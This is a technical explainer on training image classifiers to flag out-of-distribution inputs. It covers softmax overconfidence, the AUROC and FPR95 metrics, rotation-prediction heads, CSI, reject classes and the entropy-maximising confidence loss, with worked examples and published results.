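# Training Networks to Flag Unfamiliar Inputs: Self-Supervised Heads, Entropy-Maximising Losses and the Outlier Data They Need

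## Background: unfamiliar inputs and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It matters especially for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. A classifier for photographs of food will label a selfie as some dish. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give this example in their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and point out that a trustworthy system would reject the selfie or pass it to a person. A self-driving car likewise needs to recognise a scene absent from its training data.

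One approach is to retrain the network so that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect. Real examples of such inputs could help with the retraining, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will turn up in use.

### Why a classifier always picks a class

Most neural classifiers end in a function called softmax. For an input $x$ the network first computes one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for $K$ classes. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

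$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Every $p_i$ is positive and they sum to 1, so the formula divides all the probability among the classes and leaves none for "none of these". Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because subtracting 10 from every logit scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. An input that matches every class badly can therefore still get 67% for the class it matches least badly.

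The exponential also contributes to overconfidence. Doubling the first set of logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute overconfidence to the exponential because small additions to the logits change the output substantially, so the probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%.

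An obvious fix for the forced choice among known classes is to add a class for "none of these". Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that this works for realistic images. Someone has to decide whether the class covers every possible array of pixels or only natural photographs, a finite sample has to represent all that variety, and the network has to grow to capture it. Shafaei et al. also tried a training loss that treats each class separately, so that all classes can score low at once, but detection got worse on average. The forced choice is therefore not the only problem.

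Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when each of the $K$ classes holds $1/K$. A maximum-entropy output is the closest softmax can come to indicating that an input belongs to none of the classes. The maximum is about 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. The two three-class outputs above have entropies of 0.83 and 0.44, against a maximum of 1.10.

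### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data is the kind of data the network learned to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from outside that distribution. For image classifiers, researchers usually separate the two by label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers some forty detection methods, gives apples and mountains as examples of OOD images for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It also defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if, for any share short of 100%, some region holds more than that share of the first distribution and practically none of the second.

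Real datasets used as outliers can contain familiar content. Before using Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class photograph collection, as a source of outliers for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, new classes appear. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but look different, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more exactly as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged.

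Most OOD research aims to detect only semantic shift, because users generally want a classifier to cope with covariate shift. For example, it should still label a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues mention medical images as one exception, since the people in charge may prefer a model that refuses anything even slightly off its training distribution.

According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing methods rely mostly on covariate shift, although they are meant to find new classes. They therefore do well when the outliers also differ in style, but wrongly flag known classes that look unusual. A simple model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly, so a high score on easy outliers may show little about whether a detector can recognise a new class.

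Benchmarks distinguish near out-of-distribution (near-OOD) data, which closely resembles the training data, from far-OOD data, which plainly differs from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near. Both datasets are subsets of the same web collection of tiny images, and their classes are disjoint but related. For example, CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is far because both the content and the low-level statistics of its images differ from those of CIFAR-10. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe near-OOD sets as having only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having obvious covariate shift.

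ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that content doesn't clearly separate near outliers from far ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet benchmark's outlier sets by how well detectors performed on them, so "near" there means "hard to detect" by definition.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) describes several neighbouring fields with much the same aim. The closest is open-set recognition, where researchers typically split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers usually take their outliers from other datasets.

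### Scores, and two ways to improve them

A detector assigns each input an OOD score and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The baseline detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class. A low MSP suggests an unfamiliar input, so the OOD score is −MSP or, equivalently, 1 − MSP.

The MSP can still be useful for detection despite the 91% for random noise, because a detector needs only the order of the scores, which can be good even when their values are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the baseline, showed a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of scenes such as landscapes and rooms. The classifier gave its top class a probability of 72% on average, but a random CIFAR-10 image had a higher MSP than a random scene in about 95% of comparisons.

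The baseline can also fail. When a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire was given weblog text that was similar in style, the corresponding figure was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring each output by its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, $\ln K - H(p)$. The results correlated highly with those from MSP, so low MSP and high entropy give much the same information for detection.

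MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning it needs only an already trained network. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, is also post-hoc. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax, and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. This shift tends to affect ID images more than outliers, which widens the gap between their scores. Post-hoc methods avoid retraining and can leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

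Training-time methods change how the network learns. One family adds a self-supervised head, an extra output trained on a task whose labels come from the data itself, such as predicting the rotation applied to an image. The other family includes example outliers in training and pushes the network's output on them toward high entropy. Outlier Exposure (OE), from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), uses a large and varied set of real outliers. Training-time and post-hoc methods can be combined, because a retrained network still needs a score, such as MSP.

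### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier produces these values for six images:

| Image | Status | MSP | OOD score (1 − MSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | ID | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Pickup truck | OOD | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dog | ID | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Truck | ID | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| House number | OOD | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Apple | OOD | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Three OOD images and three ID images make nine pairs. The house number and the apple score higher than all three ID images, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The pickup truck scores higher than only the airplane, which adds a seventh. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 78%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

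AUROC is usually the main figure reported because it does not require choosing a threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that, for CIFAR-10, MSP reaches an AUROC of 88% on near-OOD data and 91% on far-OOD data. For CIFAR-100, it reaches 80% on near-OOD data and 78% on far-OOD data, so inputs that resemble the training data are not always harder to detect.

The AUROC also does not account for how rare outliers are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it when one class is much rarer than the other. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are outliers, a detector that flags 95% of outliers and 10% of ordinary inputs will flag nine or ten outliers and 99 ordinary inputs.

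FPR95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class, so it depends on which class counts as positive. With only three positives in the table, catching 95% means catching all three.

If OOD is the positive class, the threshold has to drop to 0.05 to catch the pickup truck. Two of the three ID images, the dog and the truck, then raise false alarms, and FPR95 is 67%. If ID is the positive class, the detector has to accept every score up to 0.20 to keep all three ID images. It then also accepts one of the three outliers, the pickup truck, and FPR95 is 33%. The same scores give an AUROC of 78% whichever class is positive, because reversing the sign of the scores along with the labels doesn't change any pairwise comparison.

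Papers differ on whether OOD or ID inputs count as the positive class. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD as positive in the OE paper, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged. Liang and colleagues count ID as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers missed. For the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report 34.7% against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% averaged over several outlier sets. These figures cannot be compared directly because they measure different errors.

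Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers cite one another while switching between ID and OOD as the positive class without saying so. OpenOOD itself switched from ID as positive in its first version to OOD as positive in v1.5. The field has not settled on OOD since then, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both count ID as positive. An FPR95 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which class the paper counts as positive.

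### Three roles for outlier data

OOD samples can be used at three stages. Training outliers appear in the training loss. Validation outliers are used only to choose settings, such as a loss weight, a threshold or which saved version of the network to keep. Test outliers are used only for the final measurement, where they stand in for the unknown inputs met in use. This works only if training and validation have given the method no more information about the test outliers than about those unknown inputs.

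When the training outliers resemble the test outliers, detection becomes ordinary supervised classification, which is far easier. A high score on such a test can therefore overstate how well the detector handles other outliers. Shafaei and colleagues trained a two-way classifier that separated one image dataset from a second almost perfectly. When they replaced the second dataset with a third that was not used in training, average accuracy over 308 combinations of datasets fell to 68%, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50%.

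Tuning can also leak information about the test outliers, even when the training loss uses no outliers. To set ODIN's temperature and pixel shift, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each test outlier set, chose the values with the lowest FPR95 on those images, and reported results on the rest. The settings were therefore tuned to the same kind of outlier as the test, although no image was used for both. Liang and colleagues found that the choice of tuning outliers seemed to matter little for their method, but Zhang and colleagues call tuning on test outliers an erroneous practice that leads to "overoptimistic results".

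Their own benchmark uses different categories for training, validation and test outliers. For CIFAR-10, the training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes and the validation outliers from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and none of these classes appears in the test. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories of training outliers reappeared among the test outliers. In the newer benchmark, validation and test outliers can still come from the same source. The other Tiny ImageNet classes make up one of the near-OOD test sets, so settings tuned on the 20 validation classes may partly fit the look of that dataset.

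## Adding a self-supervised head

In rotation prediction, a program turns each image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network learns to predict the angle. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis proposed the task in 2018 to learn image features without human labels, and called their network RotNet. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added the same task to an ordinary classifier and used the network's error on the task to detect unfamiliar images. Their method needs no outliers for training.

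### Training with a rotation head

Hendrycks and colleagues train a Wide Residual Network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. For each image, the network's penultimate layer produces a list of numbers called features, which an output layer converts into ten class logits. The rotation head is a second output layer attached to the same features, with four logits, one per angle, and its own softmax.

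During training, the class output works on the upright image and the rotation head on all four rotated copies. Write $p_y(x)$ for the probability of the correct class $y$, $R_r(x)$ for the image rotated by angle $r$, and $q_r$ for the probability that the head gives to angle $r$. The loss for one image is

$$L(x,y) = -\ln p_y(x) \; - \sum_{r \in \{0^\circ, 90^\circ, 180^\circ, 270^\circ\}} \ln q_r(R_r(x))$$

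Each term is a cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that answer. It is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The two outputs share all the layers beneath them, so training on rotation errors also changes the features that the class output uses.

Rotating a square image by a multiple of 90° only rearranges its pixels. Rotating it by 30° would blur the picture and leave empty corners, and the head could predict the angle from these artifacts without learning anything about the content.

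The loss has no weight to balance the two tasks. In the same paper's experiments on adversarial attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues average the four rotation errors and multiply the result by 0.5, so each error counts an eighth as much as it does in the unweighted loss.

The extra task does not have to lower accuracy. In one experiment, the rotation head raised accuracy from 94.7% to 95.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, and from 72.3% to 76.9% on images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions. However, when Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) also tried a jigsaw task in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, it lowered the classifier's accuracy.

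### The detection score and its signs

At test time the detector again makes four rotated copies and averages the head's error over them. It combines this average with a score from the class output, $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$, which measures how far the class probabilities $p$ are from the uniform distribution $U$. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it because it "combines well with the rotation score" and detects outliers about as well as MSP. For $K$ classes,

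$$\mathrm{KL}(U\|p) = -\ln K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i$$

This is zero when every class has probability $1/K$, and it rises as the classifier becomes more confident. It therefore tends to be high for familiar images, while the rotation error tends to be high for unfamiliar ones. In an OOD score, the KL term needs a minus sign and the rotation error a plus sign:

$$s(x) = -\mathrm{KL}(U\|p(x)) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \bigl[-\ln q_r(R_r(x))\bigr]$$

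The formula in the paper has a plus sign before each term, as does the version that Hendrycks and colleagues published at NeurIPS.

Suppose, for example, that the head assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 to the correct angles of a familiar image. The negative logarithms are 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so the mean error is 0.04. For an unfamiliar image, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the mean error is 0.62. Suppose also that the ten-class output gives its top class either 91% or 55% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine.

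| Image | Top class | KL(U‖p) | Rotation error | Score as printed | Score with the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 91% | 1.85 | 0.04 | 1.9 | −1.8 |
| Unfamiliar, classifier unsure | 55% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar, classifier confident | 91% | 1.85 | 0.62 | 2.5 | −1.2 |

With the signs as printed, the familiar image gets a higher OOD score than the unfamiliar image that the classifier is unsure about. Both unfamiliar images score above the familiar one when the minus sign is used. MSP gives the unfamiliar image in the last row the same score as the familiar one, so only the rotation error from the added head separates them.

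Hendrycks and colleagues report better detection on every outlier set they tried. That would be surprising if the class term had worked against the rotation term in their experiments, so the plus sign is probably just a misprint.

### Why the rotation error can separate images

Hendrycks and colleagues use a zebra to explain why predicting rotation forces a network to model shape. A classifier may recognise a zebra from its stripes alone, but it needs the animal's shape, such as where the legs and head are, to tell whether the zebra is upside down. The rotation head learns such cues only for the training classes. A house number or a patch of fabric has few of them, so the rotation head's probabilities spread over several angles and its error rises.

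The explanation assumes that familiar objects have an upright position. A ball looks much the same at every angle, so the best possible output for it is 25% per angle. This gives an error of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, more than twice the 0.62 of the unfamiliar image above. If balls were a training class, the rotation term would push the detector towards flagging them. An object that looks the same after a half turn, such as a playing card, has an average error of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Cells under a microscope and fields seen from the air pose the same problem.

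Rotation is ambiguous for some digits, since a 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning for Out-of-Distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier*, Boonlia, Dam and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST and measured its accuracy on digits from other sources. Adding a rotation head raised accuracy on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, from 60.9% to 64.8%, but lowered it on the house numbers of SVHN from 22.3% to 19.7%. These figures measure classification under covariate shift, not detection. Boonlia and colleagues suspect that SVHN differs from MNIST in ways that rotations cannot represent, and add that the head helps only if the rotation task is well defined.

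The head can also predict rotation accurately for an unfamiliar object. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks, and a head that learned to orient those can probably orient a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 too, so the rotation error is low even though the class is new.

Familiar objects that merely look different cause the opposite mistake. Deng and colleagues trained networks on classification and rotation together, then made hundreds of altered versions of each test set by adding noise, blur, colour changes or new backgrounds. Across these versions, the correlation between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for a set of everyday photographs. Rotation error therefore also rises under covariate shift, so a detector that uses it will flag some images of known classes in unusual conditions. Whether those are false alarms depends on how the detector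 is used, because the classifier also makes more mistakes on these images.

### Results with ten known classes

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the rotation method with MSP on eight outlier sets, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. As in the OE paper, OOD is the positive class. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Test outliers | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, rotation |
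|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3 | 99.0 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Two-valued noise | 97.5 | 99.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Computer-drawn blobs | 94.6 | 98.9 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Textures | 87.9 | 97.4 | 45.4 | 8.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.9 | 98.9 | 25.7 | 2.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 87.7 | 92.2 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.5 | 93.2 | 39.5 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Mean | 91.4 | 96.2 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

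False alarms nearly disappear for textures and house numbers, which contain none of the shapes in CIFAR-10. They fall much less for scenes, and hardly at all for the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100, although the AUROC on CIFAR-100 still rises by 3.7 points. AUROC can improve while FPR95 barely changes because FPR95 depends on the hardest outliers. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the threshold must be low enough to include many that closely resemble CIFAR-10, and at that threshold the rotation error apparently helps little.

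The mean also includes three sets of noise and computer-drawn shapes, which MSP already detected well. On the other five sets, the average AUROC rises from 88.6% to 94.5%.

The comparison changes both the training and the score, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from better features and how much from adding the rotation error at test time. The rotation score also takes more computation, since each test image needs four passes through the network instead of one.

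### Detectors trained on a single class

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, had already used a self-supervised task for detection with only one known class. They treat one class, such as dogs, as normal and train a network to identify which of dozens of geometric transformations was applied to each dog image. The test outliers are images of all the other classes. Detection relies entirely on the transformation task, because one known class gives no class probabilities to score.

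Their score uses the network's whole output for each transformation. For transformation $T_i$, they collect the softmax outputs on the training images and fit a Dirichlet distribution to them, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. A test image's normality score is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its outputs under the fitted distributions:

$$n(x) = \sum_{i} \ln p\bigl(\mathbf{y}(T_i(x)) \mid T_i\bigr)$$

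where $\mathbf{y}$ is the softmax output. The sum treats the outputs for different transformations as independent, which Golan and El-Yaniv acknowledge is typically false. One advantage of the fitted distributions is that they can allow for ambiguity. If the known class is balls, the training outputs are already spread over several angles, and a similar spread on a test image counts as normal. A simpler score, the average probability of the correct transformation, did only slightly worse in their early experiments.

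Hendrycks and colleagues split this task among three heads. They rotate each image by one of four angles, then shift it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels vertically and horizontally, which makes 36 combinations. One head predicts the rotation, one the vertical shift and one the horizontal shift. The detector adds up the probabilities that the heads assign to the correct answers over all 36 versions of a test image. The sum would be 108 if every correct answer got a probability of 1, and 33 if each head spread its probability evenly. A high sum indicates a familiar image, so this formula, which the paper calls an anomaly score, is again missing a minus sign. The paper does negate the sum for a simpler detector based on rotations alone.

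For comparison, they trained a supervised network to separate the known class from real outliers. For CIFAR-10, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR was drawn, after removing the CIFAR images. For a harder test with 30 ImageNet classes, they took the outliers from the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories, excluding the usual thousand classes. Each class served in turn as the only known one, and the AUROCs below are averages over the classes.

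| Detector | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | None | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| Rotation and translation | None | 90.1 | 77.9 |
| Rotation, translation, resizing and self-attention | None | – | 85.7 |
| Supervised network | Real images | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| Rotation and translation with OE | Real images | 95.6 | – |

On CIFAR-10 the heads, trained without any outliers, outperform the supervised network on eight of the ten classes. They do slightly worse on frogs and much worse on airplanes, where their AUROC is 77.5% and the supervised network's is 87.6%. An airplane against an empty sky may offer few cues to which way is up. Adding real outliers to the heads' training still helps. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same rotations and shifts to the outliers and use the confidence loss to train the heads towards uniform outputs on them. This raises the AUROC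 for airplanes to 90.4% and the average from 90.1% to 95.6%.

The ImageNet gap of 85.7% against 56.1% overstates the benefit of the self-supervised tasks. Part of it comes from self-attention, which lets the network compare distant parts of an image, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no supervised detector with that component. Without self-attention, the comparison is 77.9% against 56.1%. Switching the architecture to a Wide RevNet also raised the rotation-only figure from 65.3% to 77.5%, almost as much as adding the translation task did. Picking the best architecture and set of tasks from these results would mean tuning on the test outliers.

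Golan and El-Yaniv's earlier detector may have been stronger than the 2019 comparison suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues give it an average of 82.3% on CIFAR-10, while a later paper on a method called CSI lists 86.0%. Golan and El-Yaniv report a 32% improvement over the best baseline, which implies about 86% if that baseline was Deep SVDD, an earlier one-class method with an average of 64.8%. At 86%, the gain from separate heads would be about four points instead of eight.

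Self-supervision does not guarantee good detection. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a method that clusters images while learning to ignore rotations, scaling and skewing averaged 67.4%. Rotation prediction, which makes the network sensitive to such changes, reached 83.3%.

### Rotated copies as negatives

Contrastive learning is another self-supervised approach, in which a network learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to versions of other images. For an image $x$ and another version of it, $x^+$, a simplified form of the loss is

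$$-\ln \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x')/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, $\tau$ is a constant, and $x'$ runs over $x^+$ and all the negatives, which are the images that $x$ should differ from. The loss falls as the features of $x$ get closer to those of $x^+$ and further from those of the negatives.

Cropping and recolouring are the usual ways to make $x^+$. Using rotation this way can damage the features, because it teaches the network that a dog and an upside-down dog are the same. *CSI* ("contrasting shifted instances"; Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) instead treats rotated copies as negatives. A rotated dog stands in for an outlier close to the real images, and the network learns to represent it differently from the upright dog.

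CSI keeps the rotation head and adds its loss to the contrastive loss. To score a test image, it finds the most similar training image and multiplies that similarity by the length of the test image's feature vector, which tends to be greater for familiar images. It does this at each of the four rotations and adds the rotation head's logits for the correct angles, giving a score that is high for familiar images. CSI needs no outliers for training, and Tack and colleagues also select the transformation without them.

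In one-class tests, CSI reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on the 30 ImageNet classes, against 90.1% and 85.7% for the best earlier heads. On CIFAR-100, with its classes grouped into 20 broader ones, CSI reached 89.6%, against 79.8% for the best earlier head. Rotation and translation heads on the same network as CSI reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10, so the network is not the main reason for CSI's gain there. CSI scored more than nine points higher than those heads on airplanes, their weakest class. Its CIFAR-10 average is close to the 95.6% that Hendrycks and colleagues obtained by adding real outliers to the heads' training.

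When class labels are available, Tack and colleagues combine them with the rotations. Ten classes and four angles make 40 joint labels, such as "dog turned by 90°", and training pulls together the representations of images with the same joint label. This version needs no separate rotation loss, because the joint labels already include the angle.

The advantage of contrastive training does not carry over to every setting. Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling*, compare AUROCs for detectors trained on all the classes of a dataset together:

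| Training data | Test outliers | Rotation head | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 91.9 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.7 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 83.6 | 96.4 |

CSI is better than the rotation head on house numbers and worse on near-OOD images. Only the rotation head used class labels in this comparison, which may explain part of the 16-point difference when CIFAR-100 is the training data.

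Rafiee and colleagues use self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. Both networks output probabilities over 4,096 categories that they form without labels. On negatives, the student learns to spread its probability evenly across these categories. With rotated CIFAR-10 images and rotated ImageNet photographs as negatives, the detector reached 94.2% when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. When the two datasets were swapped, the same method reached only 67.6%, below the rotation head.

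The method brings outside images back into training, but they need less filtering than OE's outliers. OE assumes that every training outlier lies outside the known classes, so someone has to remove the images that don't. Rafiee and colleagues rotate the outside images, so an upside-down dog can serve as a negative even if dogs are a known class. They also warn that choosing such transformations takes knowledge of the dataset. If rotated objects are normal where the detector is used, it may learn to reject ordinary inputs.

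CSI and the self-distillation method keep rotation but use it mainly to produce negatives. Researchers also continue to study training objectives for OOD detection that do not use self-supervision. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compare four losses, all of which use class labels, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet.

### Reject classes trained on unlabelled outliers

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their method "self-supervised" although it trains on real outliers. They add several outputs, called reject classes, to the classifier's final layer, and each one means "none of the known classes". A CIFAR-10 network gets five, so its softmax divides the probability among 15 outputs.

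The network first learns the known classes in the usual way, then trains on batches that mix labelled images with five times as many unlabelled outliers. Each outlier is assigned a target among the reject classes based on the network's own output. If a reject class already has the highest probability, that class becomes the target. Otherwise, the program picks a reject class at random. Over time, different kinds of outlier can end up in different reject classes. At test time, the OOD score is the total probability of all the reject classes.

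The self-supervision therefore covers only the choice among reject classes. Training still requires images known to be outliers, which rotation prediction does not need. The method also resembles the extra "none of these" class that Shafaei and colleagues doubted could work for realistic images.

With 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers, the reject classes detected outliers better than OE on average. The mean AUROC over five test sets rose from 95.9% to 97.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 81.4% to 88.2% for CIFAR-100. The AUROC gains were smaller on near-OOD tests. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, the AUROC was 77.7%, against 77.5% for OE. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC rose by about a point, but FPR95 worsened from 26.6% to 30.1%.

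Mohseni and colleagues stress that their method needs no tuning on the test outliers, but they chose the number of reject classes by detection performance, which can't be measured without outliers of some kind. They call the effect of this number mild. That fits their CIFAR-10 results, where the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across the numbers they tried, but on CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was 5.4 points.

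The source of the training outliers mattered more. Because both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, the remaining images in that collection closely resemble the training data. When Mohseni and colleagues used shrunken ImageNet photographs instead, the average AUROC fell from 97.4% to 90.4% for CIFAR-10 and from 88.2% to 85.0% for CIFAR-100. Blending the ImageNet photographs with training images recovered only about one point for each dataset. Mohseni and colleagues suggest taking outliers from a larger collection that contains the training data, or collecting them alongside the training data.

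These results can be compared with those of the rotation head because Hendrycks et al. and Mohseni et al. used the same type of network and tested CIFAR-10 detectors on the same five photographic datasets. Their averages for the MSP baseline were also almost the same, at 88.6% and 88.7% respectively.

| CIFAR-10 detector | Training outliers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 88.7 |
| Reject classes | ImageNet photographs | 90.4 |
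| Rotation head | None | 94.5 |
| OE | Tiny Images | 95.9 |
| Reject classes | Tiny Images | 97.7 |

Training on outliers from the collection that contains CIFAR-10 gave better detection than the rotation head, which trained on no outliers. When the outliers were ImageNet photographs, the reject classes scored about four points lower than the rotation head.

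## Training for high entropy on outliers

The confidence loss trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when the input is an outlier. All training outliers share this target, so they need no class labels. The loss keeps the classifier's original outputs, whereas reject classes add outputs for outliers.

### The confidence loss

Each training step combines labelled ID inputs with outliers. With $p_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$, the network minimises

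$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\bigl[H(U;p(x'))\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $U$ to the prediction on an outlier, and the outlier weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts:

$$H(U;p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k$$

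This is the average of $K$ ordinary cross-entropies, each treating a different class as the correct label. No output can match all those labels at once, and the term reaches its minimum of $\ln K$ when every class has a probability of $1/K$.

The measure $\mathrm{KL}(U\|p)$, which the rotation detector uses as part of its score, differs from this term only by a constant:

$$H(U;p) = \mathrm{KL}(U\|p) + \ln K$$

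Since $\ln K$ doesn't depend on the network, minimising either expression gives the same result. Papers use both forms. If some ID inputs are indistinguishable from outliers, the ideal output for them lies between the label and the uniform distribution.

### The gradient on a confident outlier

Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a top probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. The outlier term is

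$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\,(\ln 0.91 + 9\ln 0.01) = 4.15$$

against a minimum of $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities. The loss is high because the network has nearly ruled those classes out.

To find how training changes the logits $f_k$, substitute the softmax formula into the term:

$$H(U;p) = \ln\sum_{j} e^{f_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k, \qquad \frac{\partial H(U;p)}{\partial f_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

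The gradient is $0.91 - 0.1 = +0.81$ on the top logit and $0.01 - 0.1 = -0.09$ on each of the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the top one falls and the other nine rise. If a step of size 1 acted on the logits directly, the top probability would drop from 91% to 80%. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, and $\lambda$ scales the gradient.

Training could also maximise the entropy $H(p)$ directly. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did this on labelled data to reduce overfitting. Their "confidence penalty" adds $-H(p)$ to the classification loss, with a weight. As *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) also derives, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence in the opposite direction, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\|U) = \ln K - H(p)$. Its gradient is

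$$\frac{\partial(-H(p))}{\partial f_k} = p_k\,\bigl(\ln p_k + H(p)\bigr)$$

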